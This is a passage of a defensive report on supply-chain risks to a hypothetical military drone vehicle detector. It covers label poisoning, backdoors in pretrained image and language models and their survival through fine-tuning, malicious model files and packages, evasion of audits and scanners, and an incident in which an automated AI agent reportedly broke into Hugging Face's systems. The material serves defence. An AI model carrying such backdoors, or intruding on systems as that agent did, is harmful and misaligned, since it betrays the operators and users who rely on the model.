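However, the attacker can't add images, so the attack works only if the trigger scene is already common enough in the data. Zhao and colleagues found that success leveled off once about 0.9 percent of the training images contained relabeled scenes. The trigger was also imprecise. In one video, a detector misfired on 11 percent of the frames in which the person and umbrella were slightly out of position. *BadDet+* (2026) reports that earlier attacks on detectors still fail in some cases even when the attacker poisons much more of the data. The success rate in the umbrella videos is therefore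 better read as the result of a well-chosen trigger than as what a typical attacker should expect.

### What 250 documents can and can't tell a drone program

In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). To test whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of a language model's training data or just a fixed number of documents, they trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models more text, as developers normally do, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest.

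Researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. They wanted the model to write normally until it encountered the trigger, then produce nonsense. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size tested. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

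The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage where the drone's contractor works. Here the backdoor made a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. A given number of poisoned examples succeeded about as often among 100,000 clean examples as among 1,000. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning web data.

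For a drone program, the lesson is that a large dataset doesn't necessarily dilute a small attack, but the program shouldn't assume that the number 250 applies to its labelers. Someone who writes a poisoned document controls both the trigger and the response to it, while a labeler controls only the response and has to use something already in the tiles as the trigger. That is a large part of why the label-only attacks on images changed a thousand or more labels.

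It is also unclear whether those image attacks depend on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the collection. Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of poisoned data within a single collection, where 0.9 percent was about 1,100 images. In a program with a million tiles, an attacker might need to alter 1,100 tiles or 9,000, and the experiment doesn't show which. Repeating it with collections of different sizes, as Souly and colleagues did for text, would help answer the question.

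Unlike a typed trigger phrase, a trigger pattern painted on a truck looks different to the detector each time, because haze, shadow, altitude and angle vary. Zhao's videos covered distances of 1 to 17 meters. In the same study, one detector's finest-grained output layer didn't respond to the trigger, probably because each part of the layer covered too small an area to include both the person and the umbrella. If an attacker used two neighboring vehicles as a trigger, the attack's success would probably depend on how many pixels separated them, which changes as the drone climbs.

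Producing gibberish is a simple behavior, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviors need more poisoned data. They also leave open whether backdoors planted early survive the training that turns a raw language model into a product. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Training the vehicle detector on new tiles from later flights might also weaken a backdoor in it, provided a different subcontractor labels those tiles.

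### Why the usual checks catch carelessness

Labeling firms have long dealt with workers who are tired, confused or rushing. Their standard checks work well against those problems but are much less effective against someone who labels nearly everything correctly and deliberately mislabels only the items that matter.

One common check is to mix in test items whose answers the firm already knows. Suppose each worker gets 50 of them. A careless worker who makes mistakes 10 percent of the time has only a 0.5 percent chance of getting all 50 right (0.9 to the 50th power). A hostile worker might alter only one label in 5,000, always for the same kind of vehicle. If the 50 items are a random selection of tiles, the chance that any of them shows that kind of vehicle is about 1 percent. The firm could improve its odds of catching this worker by adding more test items that show armored vehicles. But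 workers who see the same test tiles repeatedly may learn to recognize them, and the check would then measure only how they behave when they know they are being tested.

Another check is to have three people label each tile and accept the majority's answer. Suppose that 5 percent of labelers are hostile, that they all give the same wrong answer, and that the firm draws three labelers independently for each tile. The chance that at least two of the three are hostile is

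3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7 percent. With a single labeler per tile it would be 5 percent. Voting would be very effective against the umbrella attack, for example. The hostile labelers would win the vote on only about 13 of the 1,779 images, and the correct labels on the others would teach the detector the right answer.

This protection can vanish if one subcontractor supplies all three labelers. If the subcontractor's manager is working for the attacker and tells staff what to draw, the attacker wins every vote. A 5 percent chance of such a manager puts the chance of a wrong majority on any given tile back at 5 percent, but now either none of the subcontractor's tiles are affected or all of them can be. If instead 30 percent of the workers at one site are hostile, they will have a majority on about 22 percent of its tiles. Voting also doesn't protect against an intruder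 who changes the file after the firm has counted the votes.

### What an audit can find

The prime contractor can also have experts review a random sample of finished labels. If *f* is the fraction of labels that an attacker has altered and *n* is the number the experts review, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered label is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

Suppose an attacker has altered 200 of 1,000,000 labels, so *f* is 0.0002. Reviewing 1,000 labels then gives an 18 percent chance of finding at least one altered label, and reviewing 10,000 raises it to 86.5 percent. Those chances hold only if reviewers recognize every altered label they see. If they recognize only half, which seems plausible when the vehicle is a few dozen pixels across, the chance for 10,000 labels drops to 63 percent, and reaching 95 percent would require reviewing about 30,000.

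How the contractor draws the sample matters as much as its size. Suppose the labels arrive in 1,000 batches of 1,000, and one worker's batch contains all 200 altered labels. An auditor who checks ten whole batches reviews 10,000 labels but has only a 1 percent chance of picking the batch with the altered ones. Drawing 10,000 labels at random from the full set gives an 86.5 percent chance of including at least one altered label.

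Auditors can also narrow their search if they know what an attacker might want. If they worry that someone is relabeling armored vehicles as trucks, they only need to review the boxes marked "truck." If 200,000 of the million labels are trucks, reviewing 1,000 of them with reviewers who never miss an altered label gives the same 63 percent chance as reviewing 10,000 labels of all kinds with reviewers who miss half of the altered ones. Deleted boxes can't turn up in a sample of boxes, so auditors who worry about missing vehicles have to search whole tiles. Omitted objects were also the hardest for an automated checker to find in an experiment in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025), while invented objects were the easiest.

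The formula also doesn't account for whether auditors will recognize sabotage when they find it. If 5 percent of labels are honest mistakes, a review of 10,000 labels would find about 500 mistakes and, on average, two altered labels. An armored vehicle marked as a truck looks the same whether the worker was tired or bribed, so the auditors would probably correct it without investigating.

To tell deliberate mislabeling from honest mistakes, auditors would have to look for patterns, such as one worker whose mistakes all run in the same direction, or a vehicle type with far more errors at one subcontractor than at another. They would need records of who labeled what and a sample with more than two altered labels, so auditors who see something odd should check more of that worker's tiles before they fix anything.

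### Letting software look for the bad labels

Software can check all million labels, which is impractical for people. A typical method compares each image with the ones most similar to it and flags its label if theirs disagree. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this approach against FLIP with 3 percent of CIFAR-10's labels changed. They found that the result depended heavily on the model used to measure similarity.

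The model that the program has just trained is a poor choice for judging which images are similar in a neighbor check, because it has learned to fit the wrong labels. In an attack that made a model classify dogs with the trigger as cats, a check using the trained model scored 0.546 at finding altered labels, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same check scored 0.967 when it used a public vision model that had never seen the labels.

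Dey and Islam then deleted the suspicious images, using a related check that compares each image with the average of its class, and retrained the classifier. When the attack turned trucks into deer, deleting 6 percent of the images cut its success rate from 99.7 percent to 0.2 percent. When it turned dogs into cats, deleting a similar share still left the attack working 24 percent of the time, because some dog pictures resemble cat pictures. By the researchers' measure, 265 dog pictures could carry a cat label without looking out of place among their neighbors, while no truck picture could pass for a deer.

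A truck and an armored vehicle in a blurry overhead tile are probably closer to the dog-and-cat case. The program office also has to worry about losing good data. To catch 90 percent of the altered labels in the dog-and-cat attack, the check had to delete 2,082 correctly labeled pictures. The check is designed to pick out unusual pictures, which in a military dataset may include the only examples of a rare vehicle.

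An attacker who knows about the check can also work around it. When Dey and Islam let the attacker choose labels to evade the class-average check, the check found only 1.4 percent of them. The cruder neighbor check, which had done worse in the earlier tests, found 58.5 percent of the same labels. A contractor that tells its labeling firms exactly how it screens their work therefore makes that screening less effective.

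### Labels made by AI

Some labels come from models rather than people. A labeling firm may openly use a model to draw the first version of each box and have workers correct it. Enabled Intelligence's subcontractor Seekr is building AI agents for this kind of work. A worker paid by the task may also break the rules by running tiles through a commercial model and submitting its output. In both cases, the company that made the model has become a supplier of labels. In the second case, nobody has listed that company as a supplier, and the tiles may have left the approved system.

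Workers who label with AI can defeat the usual checks without intending to. A good model will pass a test made of ordinary items with known answers. If three workers secretly use the same model, they will all submit the same labels, so a model that gets 5 percent of tiles wrong will produce a wrong majority on that 5 percent, just as a corrupt manager could. People almost never draw exactly the same box, so if three workers return boxes that match to the pixel, the firm should ask how they made them.

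The model's mistakes may also fall on the objects a program most needs labeled correctly. A commercial model trained on few overhead images of foreign armored vehicles may label most of them as trucks. The effect would be the same as if an attacker had targeted that class across the whole dataset. Human reviewers might correct the errors, but they would have to overrule on-screen suggestions that are usually right.

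Deliberate attacks through a labeling model are possible but harder than they may sound. Jha and colleagues gave one model, the teacher, a conventional backdoor, had it label clean images, and trained a second model, the student, on those labels. The backdoor worked on 99.9 percent of pictures with the trigger in the teacher, but on only 0.2 percent in the student. The clean images didn't contain the trigger, so nothing activated the backdoor while the teacher was labeling them.

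The researchers then designed a version of their attack for this situation, and it did pass the backdoor on. For each picture, it returns a carefully chosen set of probabilities, such as 70 percent truck and 30 percent deer, instead of a single answer. A contractor that keeps only the top answer takes away the attacker's extra freedom, but the original FLIP attack needs only single answers. A backdoor in the pretrained model that the contractor fine-tunes is a separate danger.

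To trace any of this later, the contractor needs to know which model and version suggested each box. The NSA advises that whoever revises a dataset should sign the change. If a worker copied a box from an unapproved model, the worker would be the one who signed for it, and the records would not show that the model was used.

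## What risks come with a commercial pretrained model?

The invented vehicle detector begins as another company's model, which the prime contractor downloads and fine-tunes.

A commercial pretrained model brings three risks. The weights may produce hidden behavior, such as a backdoor. The model's files, or the software that opens them, may contain malicious code that attacks the contractor's computers. And the vendor may change the model later, which is hardest to notice when the model runs on the vendor's servers and customers only send it images. A control that works against one of these risks can be useless against another. For example, a virus scanner won't find a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored model does nothing unusual to the computer it runs on.

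| Risk | Who could cause it | What the buyer can inspect | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden behavior in the weights | The vendor or an employee; someone who poisoned the vendor's training data; the maker of an earlier model that the vendor built on | Every number in an open-weight file, though the numbers explain little; the model's answers to test images | Records of who trained the model and on what; tests after fine-tuning as well as before |
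| Malicious code in the files or loading software | An impostor who uploads a lookalike; a hacker who takes over a vendor's or software maintainer's account | The files and most of the software | File formats that hold only weights; opening new files on an isolated machine |
| Later changes | The vendor, or an intruder in its systems | Every changed file, if the buyer has its own copy; only the answers, if the vendor hosts the model | A frozen copy; for a hosted model, advance notice and repeated tests |

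### BadNets and the outsourced model

The stop-sign backdoor demonstration comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the first work to frame an outsourced model as a supply chain threat. *BadNets* noted that training an image model took weeks on many processors, so people paid cloud companies to do it or downloaded a finished model and adapted it. In its threat model, a user gets a model from a trainer but doesn't fully trust the trainer. The user therefore measures the model's accuracy on images the trainer has never seen, and accepts it only if the score reaches a target.

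A backdoored model can pass that test because the user's images don't contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues trained backdoored traffic-sign detectors with three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. The detectors averaged between 87 and 90 percent accuracy on ordinary signs, compared with 90 percent for one without a backdoor. They misread more than 90 percent of stop signs with the trigger as speed limit signs. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the model classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

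They also retrained such a model for a new task, recognizing Swedish signs. Its accuracy on signs with the trigger was 61.6 percent, compared with 70.2 percent for a model retrained from a clean original. The paper's better-known figure, a 25-point drop, comes from a version in which they amplified the backdoor twentyfold before release. That version was also about 4 points less accurate than the clean model on signs without the trigger, which a careful buyer might have noticed. The retraining in this experiment changed only the last layers, leaving the layers that detect shapes and colors as the attacker had made them.

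### Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor?

The vehicle detector's contractor might hope that training on a million tiles will wash out anything the vendor left behind. Sometimes it does.

If no tile contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors during fine-tuning, so nothing in the training corrects it directly. It can still disappear as a side effect, when training changes the weights it depends on. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this one training step at a time. Let *L* be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model does what the attacker wants in response to the trigger. After a training step of size *η*,

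*L*(after) ≈ *L*(before) − *η* (*g*_clean · *g*_backdoor).

The two *g*'s are gradients, the directions in which the ordinary loss and the backdoor loss rise fastest. If they point in similar directions, the product is positive and a step of ordinary training strengthens the backdoor. The step weakens the backdoor if they point in opposite directions and barely affects it if they are at right angles. An attacker who can guess the buyer's task can therefore try to build a backdoor that the buyer's training will preserve.

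In the experiment closest to the vehicle detector, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026, *Poison-then-Hide*) used overhead imagery to plant a backdoor in pretrained vision models, then trained the models to suppress it until someone fine-tuned them. In one test, the trigger worked on 0.01 percent of images before fine-tuning and on 87 percent after the simulated buyer fine-tuned every layer on clean data. A buyer who tested only the downloaded model would have missed the backdoor.

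Other recent results vary widely. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, fine-tuned backdoored image classifiers on 1 percent of the original training data. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) and *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested language models, and *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) tested models that control robots.

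| Model | Fine-tuning on clean data | How often the trigger worked afterward | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, an older image model | All layers, on a different collection of overhead images from the attacker's | 87% | Jin and colleagues |
| CLIP, trained on images and captions | Same | 49% | Jin and colleagues |
| DINOv2, trained on unlabeled images | Same | 40% | Jin and colleagues |
| Digit classifier | Handwritten digits, after the attacker had prepared for house numbers | 0.04% | Jin and colleagues |
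| Two small-photo classifiers | 1% of the training data | At least 99% | Choudhary and colleagues |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 1% of the training data | 22%, down from 61% | Choudhary and colleagues |
| Language model | A closely related task | 100% | *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* |
| Language model | An unrelated task | About 40% | *MetaBackdoor* |
| Robot-control model, backdoor in the parts that fine-tuning changes most | The user's own task | 11% | *Inject Once Survive Later* |

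Backdoors tend to survive fine-tuning when the buyer's task resembles the one the attacker prepared for, and when they are in parts of the model the buyer doesn't retrain. Older attacks were much less effective when buyers fine-tuned all the layers instead of some of them. Jin and colleagues cite one whose success rate fell from 99 percent to zero. Their own attack can also fail if the buyer's training data includes most of the images the attacker poisoned, with correct labels.

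The 87 percent figure comes from a test on digitally altered images, so it doesn't predict what would happen with the drone. The researchers added the trigger, a computed pattern, to the pixels of each test image, and the models only had to name the whole scene, such as a parking lot. The researchers didn't test the pattern on a real truck filmed from the air. However, the attacker must also anticipate the buyer's task, which is easy here because a vendor that sells a model for overhead imagery can assume that some buyers will use it to look for vehicles.

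A backdoor can also return after it has been suppressed. Jin and colleagues pruned the fine-tuned model, deleting neurons that were inactive on ordinary images. This cut the attack's success rate to 20 percent, but it also cut accuracy from about 93 to 62 percent. More training on clean images restored the accuracy but brought the attack's success rate back up to 48 percent. A drone program that cleaned its model and then updated it with new tiles could run into the same problem. One specialized defense cut the attack's success rate to about 2 percent with little loss of accuracy, but it works only on CLIP models.

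A vendor could unknowingly pass on a backdoor if someone had poisoned the web data used to train its model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of the data used to pretrain language models, then tracked the backdoors through three later stages of training. The attacks were more successful in larger models. The poisoned models' average benchmark scores stayed within a point of the clean models' scores, so a vendor could miss the backdoor if it relied on those scores.

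Choudhary and colleagues proved that no efficient program can reliably tell their backdoored models from clean ones by examining the weights, under a standard assumption about which mathematical problems are hard. How far testing can make up for this is a larger question. A program office shouldn't assume that someone has checked a model's weights just because they are open.

### Model files that run programs

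Many model files contain instructions as well as numbers. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, saves them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. When someone opens a pickle file, Python follows the instructions in it to rebuild the object, and an attacker can add an instruction to run any program. The attack happens as soon as an engineer loads the model, before anyone tests it, and requires little knowledge of machine learning.

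The attacker's program would have the same access on the vehicle detector's training server as the engineer who opened the file. It could copy the imagery, or relabel armored vehicles as trucks after the last human review.

Toolmakers have introduced formats and settings that are supposed to be safer. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) examines two of them, the "safe mode" in the Keras toolkit and the Skops library, and reports six previously unknown flaws that each let a model file run an attacker's code. In one, a settings file inside the model could name an ordinary system function, and Keras would run it as if it were a layer of the model. In another, safe mode had no effect on files in an older format, and Keras gave no warning. When the researchers reported this, Google's security team replied, "Don't rely on safe_mode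 (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection." Keras's maintainers later fixed the three flaws that were in Keras.

Hosting sites scan models for malicious code, which helps, but attackers can evade the scans. Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model, runs several scanners and labels files that pass "Safe". Digregorio and colleagues showed that attackers could distribute files exploiting the new flaws without those scanners detecting them. They also cite Protect AI, one of the scanning companies, which had found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025. That count overstates the amount of malware, since scanners sometimes flag harmless models for using a risky feature. A separate project that monitored the site for three months found 91 malicious models.

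A buyer can avoid much of this risk by accepting only the weights, in a format that can't contain executable code. But the buyer still needs the code that defines the model's structure, and Digregorio and colleagues point out that getting it from the same supplier only moves the risk to a different file.

Another control is to monitor what the computer does while it loads and runs a model. This normally involves a narrow, predictable set of actions, so an attempt to start an unrelated program stands out. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor, tested it on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and 31 demonstration attacks, and reported no missed attacks or false alarms. The monitor doesn't examine predictions, so it would not flag a detector that ignores certain trucks.

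For the vehicle detector, the contractor could open the vendor's files on a machine with no network connection and no tiles, save only the weights in a plain format, and move only that copy to the training server. This takes perhaps an afternoon. It should keep malicious code in the vendor's files away from the program's data, but it has no effect on a backdoor in the weights.

### A poisoned package and a fake model

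The software that loads a model can be malicious even when the model is clean. In December 2024, attackers compromised four versions of Ultralytics, a software package for the widely used YOLO family of object detectors. A contractor building a vehicle detector could easily choose this package. PyPI, the site that distributes most Python packages, reports in *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) that the attackers got in through the project's automated build process and then obtained the credential it used to publish releases.

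OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, reports that four versions of the package downloaded and ran cryptocurrency-mining software when a user created a YOLO model. The malicious code was in the released package but not in the public source code, so an engineer who reviewed the source would have missed it. ReversingLabs, a software security company, found that the first release meant to fix the problem contained the same malicious code. The maintainers published a clean version later that day, but two days after that the attackers published two more malicious ones. The package had about 60 million downloads overall, though only users who installed one of the four versions were at risk.

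Mining software uses a lot of computing power, which tends to attract attention. An attacker who wanted to alter a military training set could have used the same access much more quietly.

A simpler risk is that the model is an impostor. In May 2026, a fake version of an OpenAI model, called Open-OSS/privacy-filter, appeared among the most popular models on Hugging Face. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a report by the security company HiddenLayer, found that the fake copied the original's description almost word for word. Its loading script installed software that steals passwords and other data from Windows computers. The page showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, but an earlier version of the report called that number "likely artificially inflated." Attackers can probably fake download counts, so a contractor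 is safer following a link from the vendor's own website than picking a model by popularity.

### Clean weights, altered behavior

A detector's weights produce many possible boxes, each with a confidence score. Ordinary code then discards the low-scoring boxes and labels the rest. If someone changed a settings file so that armored vehicles needed a score of 0.99 to appear, the drone would report almost none of them, even though the weights would still match the vendor's.

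*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) demonstrated this kind of attack on fifteen systems that process text or both text and images. The attack changed the wrapper, which is the code that prepares a model's input and processes its output, and a matching settings file. Neither file looked suspicious by itself, but together they altered the model's answers. A check of the weights would have missed the attack because the model itself was unchanged. The result is less alarming because the attacker also has to get a secret key into the running system, and someone with that much access to a government computer probably has easier ways to attack it.

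The software that runs a model can also interfere with its training. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, wrote a malicious add-on for ONNX Runtime, a program that runs models on many kinds of chips. During training, the add-on detects images with an invisible mark and magnifies their influence on the weights. A single poisoned image could then plant a backdoor that worked more than 97 percent of the time on three standard image collections. The mark has to be in the image itself, so the attacker would need help from someone who supplies imagery, not from a labeling worker.

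Five malware scanners didn't flag the add-on. A digital signature wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it confirms who published a package, not what the package does to a model. The contractor's best protection is probably to install few add-ons and keep a record of each one.

### Models built from other models

The name on a model may identify only the last company that worked on it. Suppose the vehicle detector's vendor sells an "aerial imagery model." The vendor may have started with a university's general vision model, which the university had made by fine-tuning a technology company's model. Most of the detector's ability to recognize shapes and edges could come from the technology company's model, even though the product page doesn't name that company.

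Hugging Face has a tag for naming a model's parent. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, used these tags to trace 16,977 models that a scanner had flagged as unsafe. Of these, 3,765 had a tagged parent, and 57 had a parent that the scanner had also flagged. A total of 419 models descended from 136 of the flagged models. These counts include only tagged relationships, so the flagged models probably have more parents and descendants than the study found.

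YOLO11, an object detector from Ultralytics, had 100 direct descendants, the most of any flagged model. The flag is not evidence of a backdoor in YOLO11's weights, but a problem in one popular detector could reach many others, including some with unfamiliar names.

Models derived from a pretrained model can inherit its unsafe files as well as its weights. One flagged language model had 24 descendants, and only four had moved to a format that stores weights without code. Saving a model in such a format can stop malicious code from passing to later models, but it doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights. Fine-tuning changes the file, so a descendant won't match its parent's entry on a list of known bad files even if it has the same backdoor.

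Few developers seem to check any of this. Nguyen and colleagues found flagged models named in 5,040 public software projects. They also analyzed how 1,156 Python files used such models, and none of the recurring patterns included a check of the model's origin. These were open-source projects, and a defense contractor may be more careful. To find out, the program office can ask the vendor for the full chain of parent models and record "we don't know" if that is the answer. The chain should include any model that generated training labels, even though it contributed no weights.

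### A copy on government machines or a model on the vendor's

Once the contractor has an open-weight model, it can freeze that version, compute a hash (a short string derived from the file's contents), and store the hash somewhere safe. If anyone later changes even one weight, a new hash of the file won't match the stored one. The contractor should also hash the wrapper, the settings and the loading software, because an attacker can do a lot without changing the weights.

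This only works if people compare the hashes. In 2017, Gu and colleagues found a model on a popular download site whose listed hash didn't match its file. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. They suspected that the model's author had updated the model and forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 entries on the site had no hash.

A hash taken on the day of download can't show whether the website was already serving an altered copy of the model. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an automated AI agent had broken into its systems and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials. The company initially found no evidence of changes to public models, according to ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). A buyer with a hash received directly from the vendor could check its copy without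 relying on that finding.

Freezing software leaves its flaws unfixed. A program that froze Keras at a version before 3.9 would still have the flaw that let a settings file run system functions. The contractor can update the software while keeping the weights fixed, but it then has to test the combination again. If the vendor releases better weights, the contractor can compare them with the frozen version and decide whether to switch.

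A customer of a hosted model may never get that choice. The vendor can replace the weights, change the wrapper or send some requests to a cheaper model, all under the same product name. Many of these changes are improvements, and an honest vendor may announce them. But the customer has no file to hash, so they must rely on the vendor to tell them which version produced a response.

The vendor of a hosted model can also single out a customer, because it knows which account sent each image and sees the image. A dishonest employee or an intruder could give one military customer different answers while every other customer got the normal model's answers. Someone who publishes open weights gives everyone the same file, usually without knowing who will use it.

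The customer can watch for changes to the model by regularly sending it the same set of test images. Suppose a program sends the same 500 image tiles every week. If an update changes the answer on 1 tile in 100, the chance that at least one of the 500 answers changes is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 percent. If it changes 1 in 1,000, the chance drops to 39 percent. A new backdoor would not show up unless one of the tiles contained the trigger. An insider who recognized the weekly tiles could also keep those answers the same.

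The detector on the drone has to work without a reliable connection, so the program will use a downloaded model. A hosted model could still affect the detector through the labels. The labeling firm might use a commercial hosted model to suggest boxes, and if the vendor updates that model halfway through the job, tiles from before and after the update may follow different rules for partly hidden vehicles. If the firm records the date and model version of each suggestion, and the detector later turns out to be worse at finding vehicles under trees, the contractor can at least check whether the problem starts with the tiles labeled after the update.

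## Can government-furnished data be trusted by default?

"Government-furnished" identifies only who delivered the data. In the hypothetical vehicle detector program, the imagery comes from the program office, but a satellite company may have taken the pictures, an ally may have passed them on, and a labeling firm on another program may have drawn the boxes. Because the program office supplied the imagery, the contractor may be tempted to check it less carefully than the vendor's model. Contract law can make the government pay for bad data, but usually only after the contractor has noticed the problem.

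### Who pays for bad data

When the government lends a contractor equipment or materials, the contract normally includes the standard Federal Acquisition Regulation clause *52.245-1 Government Property* (2021). If an item arrives in a condition unsuitable for its intended use, the contractor can ask in writing for a remedy. The government's contracting officer then chooses one, such as repairing, replacing or taking back the item at the government's expense, and considers adjusting the contract. The clause does not entitle the contractor to reject the item and pick its own substitute.

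The government can also furnish an item "as is." The contractor may inspect it first, but the government doesn't promise that it will work, and the contractor pays for any repairs.

This clause probably does not cover a million image tiles, because it defines property as tangible and excludes software and intellectual property. The Department of Energy's *Part 45* (2025), a copy of the government's overhauled property rules, keeps both limits. A hard drive is clearly property, but the images on it may not be, and a download leaves nothing tangible to return. The Environmental Protection Agency has a separate clause for data, *1552.245-71 Government-furnished data* (2009), under which the contractor can get a contract adjustment if the agency fails to deliver data "suitable for its intended use." A defense program office could write a similar term into its own contracts.

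The contract should state the intended use of government-furnished data, as a dispute over microfilm shows. In 1957 the Navy ordered 36 radio transmitters from a company and supplied the manufacturing drawings on microfilm. The company made about 3,000 prints from the film and found only 505 usable as they were. The government's witness answered that only about 2 percent of the film itself was bad. In *Thompson Ramo Wooldridge Inc. v. the United States* (1966), the Court of Claims sided with the company. It reasoned that the film was meant for making prints for a factory, and it accepted that at least 75 percent of the film could not produce good ones.

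The Navy had also included a disclaimer that it did not represent the film as legible "in whole or in any particular part." The court read this as covering individual bad frames but not a mostly unusable set. But it noted that the government doesn't have to warrant what it furnishes, so a clearer disclaimer might have left the company to bear the cost.

Training data can be unsuitable in the same way. Imagery that an analyst can read easily may be nearly useless for training a detector, for example because it all shows the same three airfields. If the contract describes the imagery only as background information, the contractor will probably have a weak claim.

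A contractor may have a claim against the government even if the contract has no clause about data. According to LexBlog, which publishes lawyers' blogs, the government can be liable if it misstates facts and expects bidders to base their prices on them. This could happen if a solicitation lists 10,000 labeled images of armored vehicles but the dataset has only 2,000. When a contract dictates exactly how to do the work, courts also hold the government to an implied promise that its design is adequate. According to WSHB's *Federal Circuit Clarifies Limits of Design Liability in GSA Contract Dispute*, that promise doesn't apply when the contract sets only the result. A contract for a detector that finds 90 percent of vehicles, by any method, would therefore probably not include an implied promise about the training data.

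All of these remedies begin when a contractor complains. The Navy's contractor complained because its workers couldn't read the prints, but engineers training a model on tiles with 200 altered labels would see nothing wrong and so would have no reason to complain.

### Inspecting classified data

Before bidding, the transmitter company had three hours to look at the microfilm, or about four seconds per drawing. The Navy didn't have the staff to check every frame either. At four seconds each, one person would need about 28 forty-hour weeks to look at a million tiles.

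Security classification makes data harder to inspect. To see classified imagery before bidding, a company needs cleared staff and a room approved for classified work, which a small AI company may not have. It may have to price the work from a written description or an unclassified sample, and the sample may be cleaner than the rest of the data. After winning the contract, it can't send a suspicious image to an uncleared expert or check it on a commercial website.

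The origin of an image can also be more sensitive than the image. A program office may remove the exact time, place and sensor to protect an intelligence source, but the contractor needs those details to spot a forged or misdated file. ODNI's advice to find out where a model came from and who had access to it also applies to inherited data. The Department of Defense recommends in its testing guidebook that developers write "data cards" summarizing the sources and processing behind their training data. A contractor given imagery without the exact time, place and sensor could describe little beyond its own processing.

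As a workaround, a government reviewer with the right clearance could check the full record and sign a short statement for the contractor. The statement might confirm that the reviewer traced the files to the original sensor and compared 500 images with a second source, without naming the sensor or the source. If the reviewer had checked only the number of files, the contractor would at least know how limited the check was.

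### Where the government gets its imagery

Much of the government's imagery comes from companies. The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, is also the main buyer of commercial imagery for the military and the intelligence agencies, according to Collins (2026) in *NRO, NGA & Space Force ISR Turf War Explained*. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) oversees the purchase of analysis based on this imagery and distributes the results to federal users and allies. Because these roles were unclear, the two agencies and the Space Force had to sign agreements to settle who does what. Bennet (2026) reports in *Capella Space, ICEYE US & Umbra Lab Receive NRO Radar Commercial Augmentation Contracts* that the NRO gave three companies follow-on contracts for radar imagery in August 2026.

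NGA's Luno contracts show how a company's judgment about an image can become government data. Ten companies can compete for up to $290 million of work over five years under the first contract, Luno A, which covers unclassified computer vision and analysis (NGA, 2024). Thirteen can compete for up to $200 million under Luno B (NGA, 2025). One Luno A order went to Maxar, now Vantor, which supplies "automated AI/ML-generated object detections" of aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars (Maxar, 2025). BlackSky received a $24.4 million order for similar work (NGA, 2025).

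NGA buys these detections to help analysts, and its announcements don't mention using them to train models. But suppose the program office wants satellite imagery of a region where its drones have never flown. It finds a folder of images in which a Luno company's model has boxed the vehicles and workers at a labeling firm, perhaps under Sequoia, have corrected some of the boxes. The prime contractor receives the folder from a government address. At least three companies have shaped its contents, and one of them used a model the contractor has never tested.

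Property rules also drop the distinction between what the government supplied and what a contractor made. When the government transfers property from one contract to another, the Department of Energy's text requires the new contract to treat all of it as government-furnished, even if a contractor made it. The rule covers only tangible property, but people can easily treat datasets the same way.

### Tampering, decoys and old pictures

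An intruder can alter imagery while it sits on a government server, while a contractor processes it, or while it is being sent to the next party. The easiest point to attack may be a temporary copy, such as one left in a shared folder after a transfer. Unlike most labelers, an attacker with access to that copy can add a trigger to the images themselves.

Tampering can be cheap if part of a dataset comes from the public web. Some web datasets are lists of links to pictures on other people's websites. When a website's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the address and put different pictures there. The NSA says an attacker can often control enough of such a dataset for about $1,000, and in one case for $60. A program office that bought or borrowed a dataset might not know that some of it came from such a list.

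An adversary can also deceive the sensor without hacking anything. An army that knows when satellites pass overhead, or has noticed that drones arrive every morning, can set out inflatable tanks or disguise armored vehicles as trucks. Labelers acting in good faith will then flip the labels by marking the disguised vehicles as trucks, and the detector will learn the same error. The attack is limited because the army has to keep up the disguise, and the detector may still recognize undisguised vehicles.

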